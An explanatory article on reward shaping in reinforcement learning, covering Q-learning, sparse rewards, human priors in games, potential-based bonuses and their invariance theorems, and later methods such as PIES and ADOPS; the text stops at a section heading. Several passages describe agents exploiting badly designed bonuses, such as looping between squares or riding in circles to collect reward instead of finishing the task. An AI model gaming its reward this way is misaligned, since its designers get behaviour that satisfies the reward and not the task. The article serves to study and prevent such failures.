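# Reward Shaping and Per-Object Reward Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning, and the Human Labels They Need

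## How an agent learns from reward, and what people know before they start

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its designers write a rule that assigns numerical rewards, such as points in a game or +1 when a robot arm puts a part in place, and the agent has to discover which actions earn them without being shown the correct behaviour. The approach works on problems from Atari games to robot control, but an agent that starts with no knowledge can need millions of actions to learn a game that a person learns in a minute or two.

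Much of that gap seems to come from what the person already knew. Someone who sees a key and a locked door on the screen has a plan before touching the controls. Knowledge that an agent has before it learns from its own experience in the task is called a prior. Reward shaping supplies a prior by adding bonuses for progress, and reward decomposition does so by splitting the reward so that each object in the environment gets its own estimate of value. Both techniques depend on people to work out, for each new environment, what the objects are, where they are and what each is worth.

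### A corridor with a key and a door

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of six squares, numbered 1 to 6 from left to right. The agent starts on square 3. A key lies on square 1, a locked door fills square 5, and the goal is square 6. On each move the agent steps left or right, and it picks up the key by stepping onto it. It can enter the door square only if it has the key, and a blocked step leaves it where it was. Only reaching the goal earns a reward, which is 1, and doing so ends the episode, which is one play of the game. This rule is the environment reward, meaning the reward that defines the task before anyone adds to it.

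A state describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here it has to include both the square and whether the agent holds the key, because on square 3 the agent should go left without the key and right with it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) uses a key-and-door grid in which the agent can likewise observe whether it has collected the key.

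A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times, and the usual way is to discount later rewards. A reward that comes *k* steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The shortest successful route takes seven moves, two to the key and five back to the goal, so the reward for reaching the goal comes six steps after the first move's reward. If γ is 0.9, that reward is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, from the start. An optimal policy earns the largest expected discounted sum from every state. Here that means fetching the key and then walking right.

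The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking that action in a given state and then following a given policy π:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Under the optimal policy, stepping left from square 3 without the key has a Q-value of 0.53. Stepping right has a Q-value of 0.43, because the agent must then walk back, and the two wasted moves multiply the eventual reward by 0.9 two more times. Once the agent has the key, stepping right has the higher Q-value, 0.81 compared with 0.66 for left. An agent that had all these Q-values could act without planning, by looking up its state and taking the action with the higher value.

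The agent begins with neither the numbers nor the rules of the corridor. Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the numbers from play. After each move the agent notes the state *s* it was in, the action *a* it took, the reward *r* it received and the state *s′* where it ended up, and it revises one entry in a table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b)]

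The square bracket holds a new estimate of the move's value, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action *b* in the new state, according to the current table. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate shifts towards the new one.

### Why a single reward at the end is hard to learn from

Suppose every entry in the table starts at zero and α is 0.5. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every update averages zero with zero, so the entries stay at zero. With all actions valued equally, the agent can only choose among them at random. This is the exploration problem. It is mild in the corridor, where an agent that moves at random needs 40 moves on average to fetch the key and reach the goal.

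Larger versions are much harder. DoorKey, a standard test game, has two rooms with a locked door between them and a key in the room where the agent starts. The agent must turn, walk, pick up the key and unlock the door. According to *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it earns nothing for taking the key or opening the door, only a reward at the goal that shrinks the longer it has taken. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains that random behaviour does badly there because the action that picks up the key works only in the few states where the agent stands correctly in front of it, and the action that opens the door works in only one state. The reward is sparse in the proper sense, meaning that an agent acting at random almost never receives it.

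After first reaching the goal, the agent still needs several more successes to learn the route. In the corridor, the first success changes only one number in the table, the value of stepping right from the door square with the key, which goes from 0 to 0.5. The agent has not yet learned anything about the key. On the second success, the square before the door gains a value of about 0.23 (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5), on the third the square before that gains some value, and so on. If the agent takes the shortest route every time, it must succeed seven times before the first step towards the key has any value. Even then, that step's value in the table is about 0.004, while its true value is 0.53. The credit assignment problem is working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a late reward. A sparse reward makes this harder because all the value has to spread back from one place.

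*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proves that the estimates converge to the optimal Q-values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and keeps its values in a lookup table. The rewards must also be bounded, and the learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace (their sum infinite, the sum of their squares finite). These conditions make the guarantee a weak one, and the proof puts no limit on how long convergence takes.

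*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) trained two deep relatives of Q-learning, which replace the table with a neural network, on DoorKey grids of three sizes with the same rules. With ordinary training for up to a million steps, the average best success rate was 100% on the 8×8 grid, 62% on the 12×12 grid and 24% on the 16×16 grid. The paper also tracked the network's value estimates along one recorded episode during training. The estimates were flat at first and rose only gradually around the moments when the agent took the key and opened the door, moments that a person would have marked as important straight away.

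### Where people can put what they know

A designer can add human knowledge through the reward, the structure of the value function, or the description of the state. For example, the designer might give the agent extra reward for taking the key. The value function maps states and actions to Q-values, and the designer might split it into separate estimates for the key and the goal, which are combined when the agent acts. The designer might also describe the state as a list, such as "key, square 1; door, square 5", instead of giving the agent raw screen pixels.

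These interventions use two kinds of information that are easy to confuse. An object label is a description, supplied by people, of what an object in the environment is and where it is, such as "There is a key on square 1." A reward weight is the number that sets how good or bad it is to touch an object or complete a step, such as the 0.2 in "Taking the key is worth 0.2."

The second figure comes from DenseDoorKey, a version of the game described in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026). Its designers added rewards of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.4 for unlocking the door, on top of the 1 for reaching the goal. They also added 0.01 for each step towards the current target and subtracted 0.01 for each step away from it. This step reward needs both kinds of information. A person or a program must label the key's location,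 and a person must set the weight of a step, here a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal.

The labels and the weights can also be wrong independently. A program might find every key on the screen correctly and still use a bad value for keys. If the task changed so that the agent had to leave the key alone, every label would stay correct, but the weight for keys would have to change sign. Nobody could work out from the grid alone that 0.2 and 0.4 were the right numbers, because they depend on what the designers want and on how the agent learns.

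### What players bring to an unfamiliar game

One way to measure how much a prior helps is to remove it. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) did this with a browser game of platforms and ladders. The player steers a small figure to a key and then to a door, avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The game restarts if the figure hits the spikes or the creature, or falls below the lowest platform. The only reward is +1 for reaching the door with the key, so the task is a larger version of the corridor.

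A separate group of 120 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, played each version of the game. The players knew that the arrow keys were the controls and that they should finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal. They had at most 30 minutes and earned a dollar for finishing. All versions had the same underlying structure, reward and shortest route, and most differed only in how the game looked. The averages were as follows.

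| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meaning hidden: objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Surfaces hidden: empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meaning reversed: dangers look like treats, key and door look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
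| Surfaces hidden, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Meaning hidden, and decoy blocks cover the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of this visual knowledge hidden at once | 20 | 40 | about nine times the original |

Changes to physics and controls slowed players less. Players needed close to 3 minutes when the whole window was rotated by 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways. Reversing the arrow keys had about the same effect.

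In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. In the version that drew both as plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first, and after taking it, players needed a larger share of their playing time to get to the door. Knowledge of keys and doors had made up for the missing reward signal in the original game, because players could use it to work out the order of steps before they received any reward.

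Players could still see the blocks, though, and went to look at them. In the version with decoys, coloured blocks covered every space on the platforms and most had nothing behind them, so the real objects no longer stood out. This hurt players' performance more than any other single change, on all three measures.

The decoys were added to the version that already had plain blocks, so their effect is the further increase over that version. Hiding what objects mean added 2.5 minutes to the original time, and hiding which blocks were objects added another 3.4. Deaths rose by 7.8 and then by 9.1, and states visited by about 4,200 and then about 5,000. The second increase is larger each time, though not by a wide margin, and some of the difference may be because the decoys also gave players more places to check. When reporting this result, Dubey and colleagues call the idea of an object "perhaps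 more important" than knowledge of what objects mean. They are firmer in their introduction, where they present as a key finding that general priors about objects and visual consistency matter even more than specific knowledge such as what keys are for, and in their final ranking, where they put the idea of an object first.

In the version with reversed meanings, the spikes and the creature looked like ice cream and coins, the ladder looked like fire, and the key and the door looked like things that kill. Players did significantly worse than with plain blocks, so a wrong prior about meaning hurt them more than having none. They still finished sooner on average than players who faced the decoys (6.1 minutes against 7.7, though the paper reports no significance test for this difference). Mistaking what every object meant appears to have hindered players less than not knowing where the objects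 were.

The study suggests that, for these players in this game, knowing in general that there are objects and that they are worth investigating mattered more than knowing what any particular object meant. Similarity was nearly as important as this general knowledge of objects. A player who learns that one texture will bear weight can normally apply this to every platform with the same texture, and when players could not do this, the game took 7.6 minutes. Dubey and colleagues add that infants seem to acquire these kinds of knowledge in order of their importance in the game, from a notion of bounded objects at about two months to quick recognition of particular objects at 18 to 24 months. The match is suggestive, but it rests on one game and a handful of categories.

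The 20-minute figure for the last version is probably too low to reflect its difficulty. Many people gave up before finishing, even after the pay was raised to $2.25, and the 30-minute limit cut off the slowest. Some who finished said they managed it only by memorising the game.

### What happened when a learning agent met the same masks

The altered games might have slowed down any player, with or without prior knowledge, because they were harder to look at. To test this, Dubey and colleagues also trained a learning agent on altered versions. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the agents of the time. Even on the smaller game, a standard algorithm did not come close to a solution in 10 million steps, so they chose one that gives the agent an extra reward for curiosity.

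Hiding the meaning of objects, hiding objects among decoys and hiding which surfaces would bear weight made no significant difference to this agent, because it started with no knowledge of things like keys or ladders. Only the loss of visual similarity hurt it, nearly doubling the number of interactions it needed. The paper attributes this to a prior about similarity built into the agent's convolutional network, a kind of neural network that applies the same pattern detectors all over an image. In an earlier comparison on the original small game and a redrawn version, the agent took about 4 million actions on each, while people took roughly 3,000 on the original and 6,500 on the redrawn version.

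The result answers the objection, but not conclusively. The agent's results are averages over five successful training runs, so they would not reveal a mask that made failure more common without slowing the runs that succeeded. The experiment showed that people do much worse when they can't use their knowledge about objects, while an agent that never had this knowledge does not. It did not test whether an agent given that knowledge would learn faster, which would require further experiments on agents.

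The gap between people and agents that learn from nothing has not closed since. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with several kinds of program on small grid games whose sprites were plain colours, with no hint of what any colour stood for. People solved 75% of the levels they played. A tuned deep Q-learning agent solved 28% and needed orders of magnitude more experience. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their thinking before they answer, came much closer to the human pattern, and the best of them solved 65% of levels with no training on the games. However, these models already had knowledge from their earlier training, and they received each screen as text giving the colour and grid position of every object. They therefore did not have to work out how the screen divided into separate objects, which was the knowledge that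 mattered most to the players of 2018.

Sharony and colleagues borrowed the masking idea to test a program that has priors about meaning. They used a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to pick out promising stretches of an agent's past experience for the agent to learn from more often. This raised the success rate on the 16×16 DoorKey grid from 24% to 92%. They then altered the images sent to the vision-language model but not the agent's own input. Learning slowed markedly when they swapped the sprites so that traps looked like goals. It also slowed markedly when they replaced the objects with random patterns, and in that case the method did no better than a standard one that uses no knowledge of meaning.

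A prior can also hurt a player when nothing on the screen is false. Dubey and colleagues describe a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space around them. Thirty people played it. They assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

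## Adding bonuses without changing the best policy

With reward shaping, the agent learns to maximise R + F, where R is the environment reward and F is the designer's bonus. The behaviour that maximises this sum may be useless for the task.

### A bonus that pays for going in circles

A simpler corridor than the one with the key shows the problem. The agent starts on square A, with B, C and the goal ahead in a line, and it can step forward or back. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ at 0.9, walking straight to the goal gives a discounted return of 0.9², or 0.81.

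Suppose the designer adds 0.5 for every step forward, including the last, with no penalty for stepping back. The direct walk is now worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5, or about 2.17. An agent that steps back and forth between A and B forever collects 0.5 on every other move, for a total of 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or 2.63. Going to B and then shuttling between B and C earns even more, 2.87. The best policy for the altered task therefore never reaches the goal. Even on square C, turning back is worth 2.37, compared with 1.5 for finishing. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998, when an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in circles instead.

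Subtracting 0.5 for each step back nearly fixes the problem. The agent gets 0.5 now and loses 0.5 one move later, but discounting reduces the later penalty to 0.45, so each loop still gains 0.05. The step reward in DenseDoorKey, plus or minus 0.01, has the same flaw whenever γ is below 1. It hardly matters there because the amounts are so small. At a γ of 0.99, looping forever would yield about 0.005, compared with 1 for reaching the goal.

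### The potential-based bonus

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe whatever the environment. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, to express how promising the state looks. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem applies to Markov decision processes, the standard model of a task, which consist of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function and a discount factor. If the bonus has this form, the same policies are optimal with and without it. Φ can be any function of the state, even an unhelpful one, as long as it stays fixed during learning and the γ in the bonus is the task's own discount factor. With infinitely many states, Φ must also be bounded.

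When γ is 1, two more conditions apply. Every policy must lead, with probability 1, to an end state that the agent cannot leave and where it earns no further reward, and the potential of that state must be zero (Klassen, 2016, lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

To see why the theorem holds, take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, … , s_T and add up the discounted bonuses:

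[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and last appears twice in the sum, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, with the same discount and opposite signs. These terms cancel (the sum "telescopes"), leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero if the sequence continues forever, and is zero if the sequence stops at an end state with a potential of zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore shifts the expected return (the discounted sum of rewards) of every policy by the same constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

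The same argument applies from any state onwards, which gives the rule for Q-values:

Q*_shaped(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

All the actions available in a state lose the same amount, and the best one remains the best.

Klassen proves this rule by algebra instead. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets Q*(s, a) equal to the expected value of R + γ max_b Q*(s′, b). Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

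Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_b (Q*(s′, b) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ as the Q-values. Shaping subtracts the same Φ from every policy's Q-values, so a policy that is slightly worse than the best in the shaped task is worse by the same amount in the original. This is useful because practical agents rarely find the exact optimum.

In the corridor, let the potentials of A, B and C be 0, 0.5 and 1, and let the goal's potential be 0. Stepping from A to B adds a bonus of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and stepping from B to C adds 0.4. Stepping back from B to A subtracts 0.5, and entering the goal subtracts 1. The table compares three plans that start from A.

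| Plan | Total with 0.5 per forward step | Total bonus from potentials | Total with potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 2.17 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Loop between A and B for ever | 2.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to B, then loop between B and C for ever | 2.87 | 0 | 0 |

Some steps in a loop still earn a positive bonus, but every plan earns the same total bonus, −Φ(A), which is 0 here. The plans therefore differ only in their environment reward. The bonus of −1 for entering the goal only takes back what the agent received on the way.

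Some potentials are more helpful than others. Klassen points out that if Φ equals the optimal value of each state, the optimal values in the shaped task are all zero. In the corridor, those potentials are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The bonus and reward for every correct step then add up to exactly 0, and every wrong step brings an immediate loss, such as 0.19 for stepping back from C, so the agent no longer has to look ahead. A designer who chooses a potential is therefore guessing how much each state is worth, which requires knowing where the goal is and roughly how far away it is.

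### What the converse claims

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which is easy to overstate. If a bonus that depends only on the move cannot take the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then some environment exists in which adding it changes the optimal policy. In their words, other transformations may fail "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is also safe, but that adds no guidance.)

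The converse guarantees harm only in some environment, so a bonus that doesn't come from a potential may be fine in a particular one. In this corridor, a flat bonus of 0.2 for each forward step would be harmless, because finishing remains the best plan from every square as long as the bonus is below about 0.27. If the designer halved the reward at the goal, the limit would fall to about 0.13 and the same bonus would trap the agent. A designer who knows the environment well can therefore use other bonuses safely, but designers usually lack that knowledge, since people use reinforcement learning largely when nobody has worked out the answer in advance. Bahrpeyma (2026) warns against reading the converse as a rule that every useful bonus must come from a potential, in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of bonuses that change during training.

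### Shaping is a choice of starting values

If the bonus shifts every Q-value by a known amount, the designer could instead add that amount to the initial Q-values. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this has the same effect.

The proof compares two Q-learning agents. One starts with some table Q₀ and receives the bonus. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no bonus. Feed both the same experiences with the same learning rate. If the second table exceeds the first by exactly Φ before an update, the errors that drive the two updates are

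- with the bonus: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)
- without it: r + γ max_b [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Because Φ(s′) is the same for every action b, we can move it outside the maximum, so the two lines are equal. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, and by induction the gap between them stays Φ throughout learning.

In the corridor, suppose the first table starts at zero, α is 0.5 and each agent steps from A to B. The error for the agent with the bonus is the bonus itself, 0.45. The error for the agent without it is 0.9 times the starting value of B, which is also 0.45. Both agents therefore make the same update, raising their value for stepping right from A by 0.225.

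To also behave alike, the two agents must choose actions based only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Wiewiora notes that almost all the usual rules do this, including always taking the best action, ε-greedy, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best action otherwise, and softmax, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. A rule that compared Q-values with a fixed threshold would not qualify. The equivalence also holds for Sarsa, which is similar to Q-learning but updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

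The result gives another reason why a poorly chosen potential cannot change what Q-learning eventually learns. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof holds for any starting table, and a potential only sets the starting table. A bad starting table can still slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work on goal-reaching tasks in which starting values below the optimum can make the time to first reach the goal grow exponentially with the numbers of states and actions. In environments without randomness, starting values above the optimum keep that time polynomial. An agent with a table could skip the bonus and start its values at Φ, as Wiewiora recommends. The bonus may still be useful where states are continuous and there is no table.

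### Why the end of an episode needs zero potential

The remainder in the telescoped sum, γ^T Φ(s_T), does not change the best policy if it is the same whatever the agent does. In a task that ends, however, the agent influences when the task ends and in which state, so the remainder can vary. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that a non-zero potential at an end state can change the policy the agent converges to. The standard remedy is to set Φ to zero at every end state.

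Suppose square A also has a trapdoor that ends the episode with no reward, and someone gives it a potential of 1. Jumping through it earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 at once. Walking to the goal still earns 0.81 in total, so the best policy is to jump. If the trapdoor's potential is zero, jumping earns nothing.

This mistake is easy to make because someone who has written down 0, 0.5 and 1 for A, B and C would naturally continue with 1.5 for the goal. In the plain corridor, that would only increase the reward for finishing, by 0.9³ × 1.5, or about 1.09 from A. With two exits, it could determine which one the agent prefers. When a program learns the potential from data, the value at the end states won't necessarily be zero, so the designer has to set it to zero explicitly.

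### Potentials that change during learning

Designers often want to revise Φ, because a person has improved on an early guess or because a program estimates it from the agent's experience. Bahrpeyma sets out a result of Devlin and Kudenko (2012) for this case. If Φ_k is the potential in force at move k, the bonus must be

F_k(s, a, s′) = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s)

The value the agent gains on entering a state is then the value it loses on leaving, even if Φ changes on every move. The bonuses sum to −Φ₀(s₀), and the optimal policies stay the same, provided the potentials remain bounded and the potential at the end of an episode does not depend on what the agent did.

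The potential added when the agent arrives at a state must match the one subtracted when it leaves. Suppose the designer raises the potential of B from 0.5 to 0.8, and a faulty program uses the new value for arrivals and the old one for departures. Stepping from A to B adds 0.72 to the reward, and stepping back subtracts 0.5, which discounting reduces to 0.45. The agent gains 0.27 from each loop, so it again has a reason to walk in circles.

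Some potentials seem to change over time but are fixed functions of the state. In the corridor with the key, a designer might want the left end to have the higher potential until the agent takes the key, and the right end afterwards. Whether the agent holds the key is part of the state, so one fixed function can cover both cases and the 1999 theorem applies directly.

Bahrpeyma adds a limit to the 2012 result. The result holds for the original task if Φ depends only on the time, or on a summary of past events that could be part of the state. If Φ depends on the agent's own value estimates, the result applies to a much larger process whose state includes the agent's memory, and it does not guarantee that the best policy in the original task stays the same. The survey nevertheless puts two methods that derive potentials from learned values in its strongest class of guarantee. A note explains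 that this label covers the form of the bonus and not the procedure that updates it, but someone who reads only the table would miss the distinction.

### Advice about actions

People often know what to do without knowing what a state is worth. "Go right" is advice about an action, and a potential over states can express it only indirectly. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) therefore let the potential depend on the action too. In their look-ahead version the bonus is

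F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. The bonuses still telescope, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), which differs between the actions in a state. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, explain the consequence: to recover the optimal policy, the agent must add Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values before it picks an action.

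If the agent doesn't add the potential back when comparing actions, advice that favors an action can make the agent avoid it. On square B, stepping right has a true Q-value of 0.9 and stepping left has 0.73. If stepping right has a potential of 0.5 everywhere and stepping left has 0, the optimal policy's shaped Q-values on B are 0.4 for right and 0.73 for left. An agent that took the action with the higher shaped value would go left. Adding back the 0.5 restores the correct order.

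### The dispute over arbitrary advice

Even potentials over actions can fail to encourage what an expert intends. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) describe an expert who wants to encourage one action in two different states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other and the agent repeats it there, the bonus for that transition is 1 − 1 = 0, ignoring discounting, so the agent gets no encouragement. They wanted the expert to be able to specify any reward R†, such as +1 for each step right or down, and have a program find potentials that produce it.

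Their program learns a second table, Φ(s, a), alongside the agent's Q-values, using −R† as the reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The left side is the look-ahead bonus, so on average the agent receives the expert's reward as a difference of potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that this shifts the Q-values only by the starting potential Φ₀. By their argument, if the second table starts at zero, there is no shift and the agent can act on its Q-values as they are.

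They tried this on a 20 × 20 grid with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right, using the advice to go right or down. When the advice was added directly as a bonus, the agent got worse over time because it found a loop that let it keep collecting reward. With the converted advice, the agent learned considerably faster than one without advice. The method also did best of five variants at balancing a pole on a moving cart. The advice was good in both tests, so neither checked whether the method would follow bad advice too closely.

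Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error. The 2015 derivation adds up the bonuses from the first move of learning, when the potential Φ₀ is zero. But a Q-value at a later time t adds up bonuses only from t onwards, so it shifts by −Φ_t(s, a), which is no longer zero. The claim was suspect even without this correction, because once Φ has settled, it equals minus the long-run value of the advice. Subtracting it from a Q-value therefore adds the value of the advice to the value of the task, and the agent maximises R + R†, as if the advice had been added directly to the reward.

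The counterexample is a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor γ of 0.3, and a bad expert who gives a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. On a square next to the goal, finishing is worth 1. If the advice is added as a plain bonus, stepping away also earns 1 and the agent can return and repeat the move, which makes stepping away worth about 1.10. In 50 runs, the agent with the converted advice did not settle on the shortest route. Raising the initial rate of random exploration from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 did not help.

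They then corrected the method by having the agent add the current Φ_t back when choosing an action. The agent now found the shortest route with the bad expert, but with a good expert it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. When advice is always positive, Φ becomes more and more negative during learning, so the correction subtracts more than the earlier bonuses added and pushes the agent away from the actions the expert recommends.

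Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the environment reward only and learns Φ separately, as before. It then picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. Φ is the negative of the advice's value, so subtracting it favours the advised actions early on. Once ξ is 0, the advice has no effect, and the agent converges to the optimal policy if ordinary learning would.

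In the tests, PIES found the shortest route despite the bad expert. With good experts, it learned faster than the agent without advice, although the gain on the 2 × 2 grid was small. The evidence that it can do both at once is weaker than it looks, because on that grid the researchers chose C separately for each expert, fading bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. Someone who doesn't know whether the advice is good cannot make that choice. With a slow fade, the agent would still reach the optimal policy, but bad advice would delay it more.

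### Bonuses that depend on what the agent does

A bonus from a potential over states adds the same total to every policy's return from a given start state, and PIES eventually gives no advice. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a bonus could keep favouring some actions without changing which ones are optimal. They were interested in curiosity bonuses, which a program computes for itself when the agent reaches unfamiliar states.

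The ADOPS method keeps separate estimates of future environment reward and future bonuses. When the agent acts, the program compares the action with the agent's current policy on environment reward alone. If the action is worse, the program lowers the bonus, only if needed and only by enough to make the action worse in total as well. If the action is at least as good, the program raises the bonus only if needed to make the total at least as good.

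Forbes and colleagues prove that some bonuses of this kind preserve the best policy but cannot be written in potential-based form. This is compatible with the 1999 converse, which only rules out non-potential-based bonuses that are safe without knowledge of the environment. ADOPS uses such knowledge because it relies on value estimates for the particular task. The proof needs these estimates to be accurate or to have bounded error. It also assumes that the learning algorithm settles only on "stable" policies, roughly those where changing one action in one state would not give a policy that the algorithm strictly prefers.

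They tested ADOPS on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with extremely sparse rewards, using a curiosity bonus known as random network distillation (RND). Two earlier conversions of curiosity bonuses into potential-based form did badly:

- The conversion that pays out bonuses during the episode and takes them all back on the last move never scored a point, though they ran each version only once. To cancel out after discounting, the final charge has to grow with the length of the episode. At a γ of 0.99, an amount owed for 1,000 moves grows about 23,000-fold.
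- The conversion that takes each bonus back one move later did significantly worse than RND alone, over ten runs in each of two versions.

A modified version of PIES that reduced the curiosity bonus to zero by the middle of training did well at first, but its scores fell as the bonus faded and never recovered.

Three variants of ADOPS all beat PIES over 20 runs each, with p-values below 0.0001. Forbes and colleagues report a significant gain over RND, the uncorrected bonus, only for the variant that phases the correction in gradually as the value estimates improve (p = 0.038). That is one significant result among several comparisons on a single game, so it is weak evidence that keeping the best policy unchanged also raises scores.

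### What survives in deep reinforcement learning

The failure of the end-of-episode charge shows that a bonus can satisfy an invariance theorem and still ruin learning, because the theorem covers how policies rank and not how an agent finds a good one. For a fixed potential, this is mostly reassuring, since the guarantee doesn't depend on the learning method. Replacing the table with a neural network doesn't change the task, so the optimal policy stays the same. Adding a replay buffer, a store of past moves that the agent learns from repeatedly, doesn't change the task either, since the correct bonus for a stored move never changes.

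Wiewiora's equivalence is less robust. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it holds for neural networks. Adjusting a network's parameters to change the value of one state also changes its estimates for others.

Even adding a constant to the potential can affect how a network learns. Suppose we add 1 to the potentials of A, B and C and leave the goal's at 0. The theorem still applies, since every plan from A earns the same total bonus of −1. But the net reward for entering the goal falls from 0 to −1, so the first time the agent succeeds, it receives its worst reward so far. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025) found measurable effects of such constants in deep reinforcement learning, and recommends tuning the constant.

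Changing potentials and replay buffers are a harder combination, because a stored move carries a bonus from an older version of Φ. Bahrpeyma distinguishes three ways of handling it:

- **Keep the bonus as it was.** The program stores both potentials with the move. The bonuses still telescope along the original episode, but each training batch mixes moves from many versions of Φ, so the network has to fit a moving target.
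- **Recompute both potentials with the current Φ.** Each batch is then consistent with the fixed-potential theorem, but the agent faces a slightly different shaped task after every revision.
- **Recompute only the arrival potential.** The terms no longer cancel, and the guarantee is gone.

Freezing Φ for long stretches and emptying the buffer at each revision nearly restores the guarantee but discards experience. Bahrpeyma, who does not claim to have searched systematically, found no controlled study comparing these options. The question matters in practice, since Bahrpeyma leaves one recent method, which gets its potentials from a vision-language model, unverified because its published description does not make clear how it recomputes stored bonuses. Agents that learn only from fresh experience avoid the buffer problem, but they still have to adapt to a changing reward.

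The moving target becomes more serious when the potential comes from the agent's own value network, because the network then learns from rewards that depend on its own output. Researchers have analysed this feedback for agents that store values in a table, but according to Bahrpeyma, the usual theoretical results do not cover it when the agent uses neural networks and experience replay.

The last common complication is that many deep learning programs normalise rewards, dividing them by a running estimate of their typical size. Under the original theorem, dividing all rewards by one fixed positive number doesn't change the best policy. But a running estimate can change between the moment the agent gains a potential and the moment it gives it up, and the two amounts then no longer cancel exactly. If the divisor doubled between stepping to B and stepping back, the loop between A and B would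 give a net gain of 0.225. Real divisors usually drift much more slowly, so the error should be small late in training and larger at the start. Bahrpeyma treats normalisation as an implementation choice, not a condition for invariance, and suggests monitoring the task reward and the bonus separately. That seems a little lenient for early training, when the estimate changes most and the agent depends most on the bonus.

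## How much a good bonus speeds learning

The invariance theorem compares policies, so it puts no limit on how long an agent takes to find the best one. A potential of zero everywhere satisfies the theorem and changes nothing, while one that falls as the agent nears the goal also satisfies it and can slow learning. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) pointed out that Ng, Harada and Russell had shown faster learning only by experiment. Nobody had really analysed which bonuses speed learning and which delay it.

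### How far ahead the agent has to look

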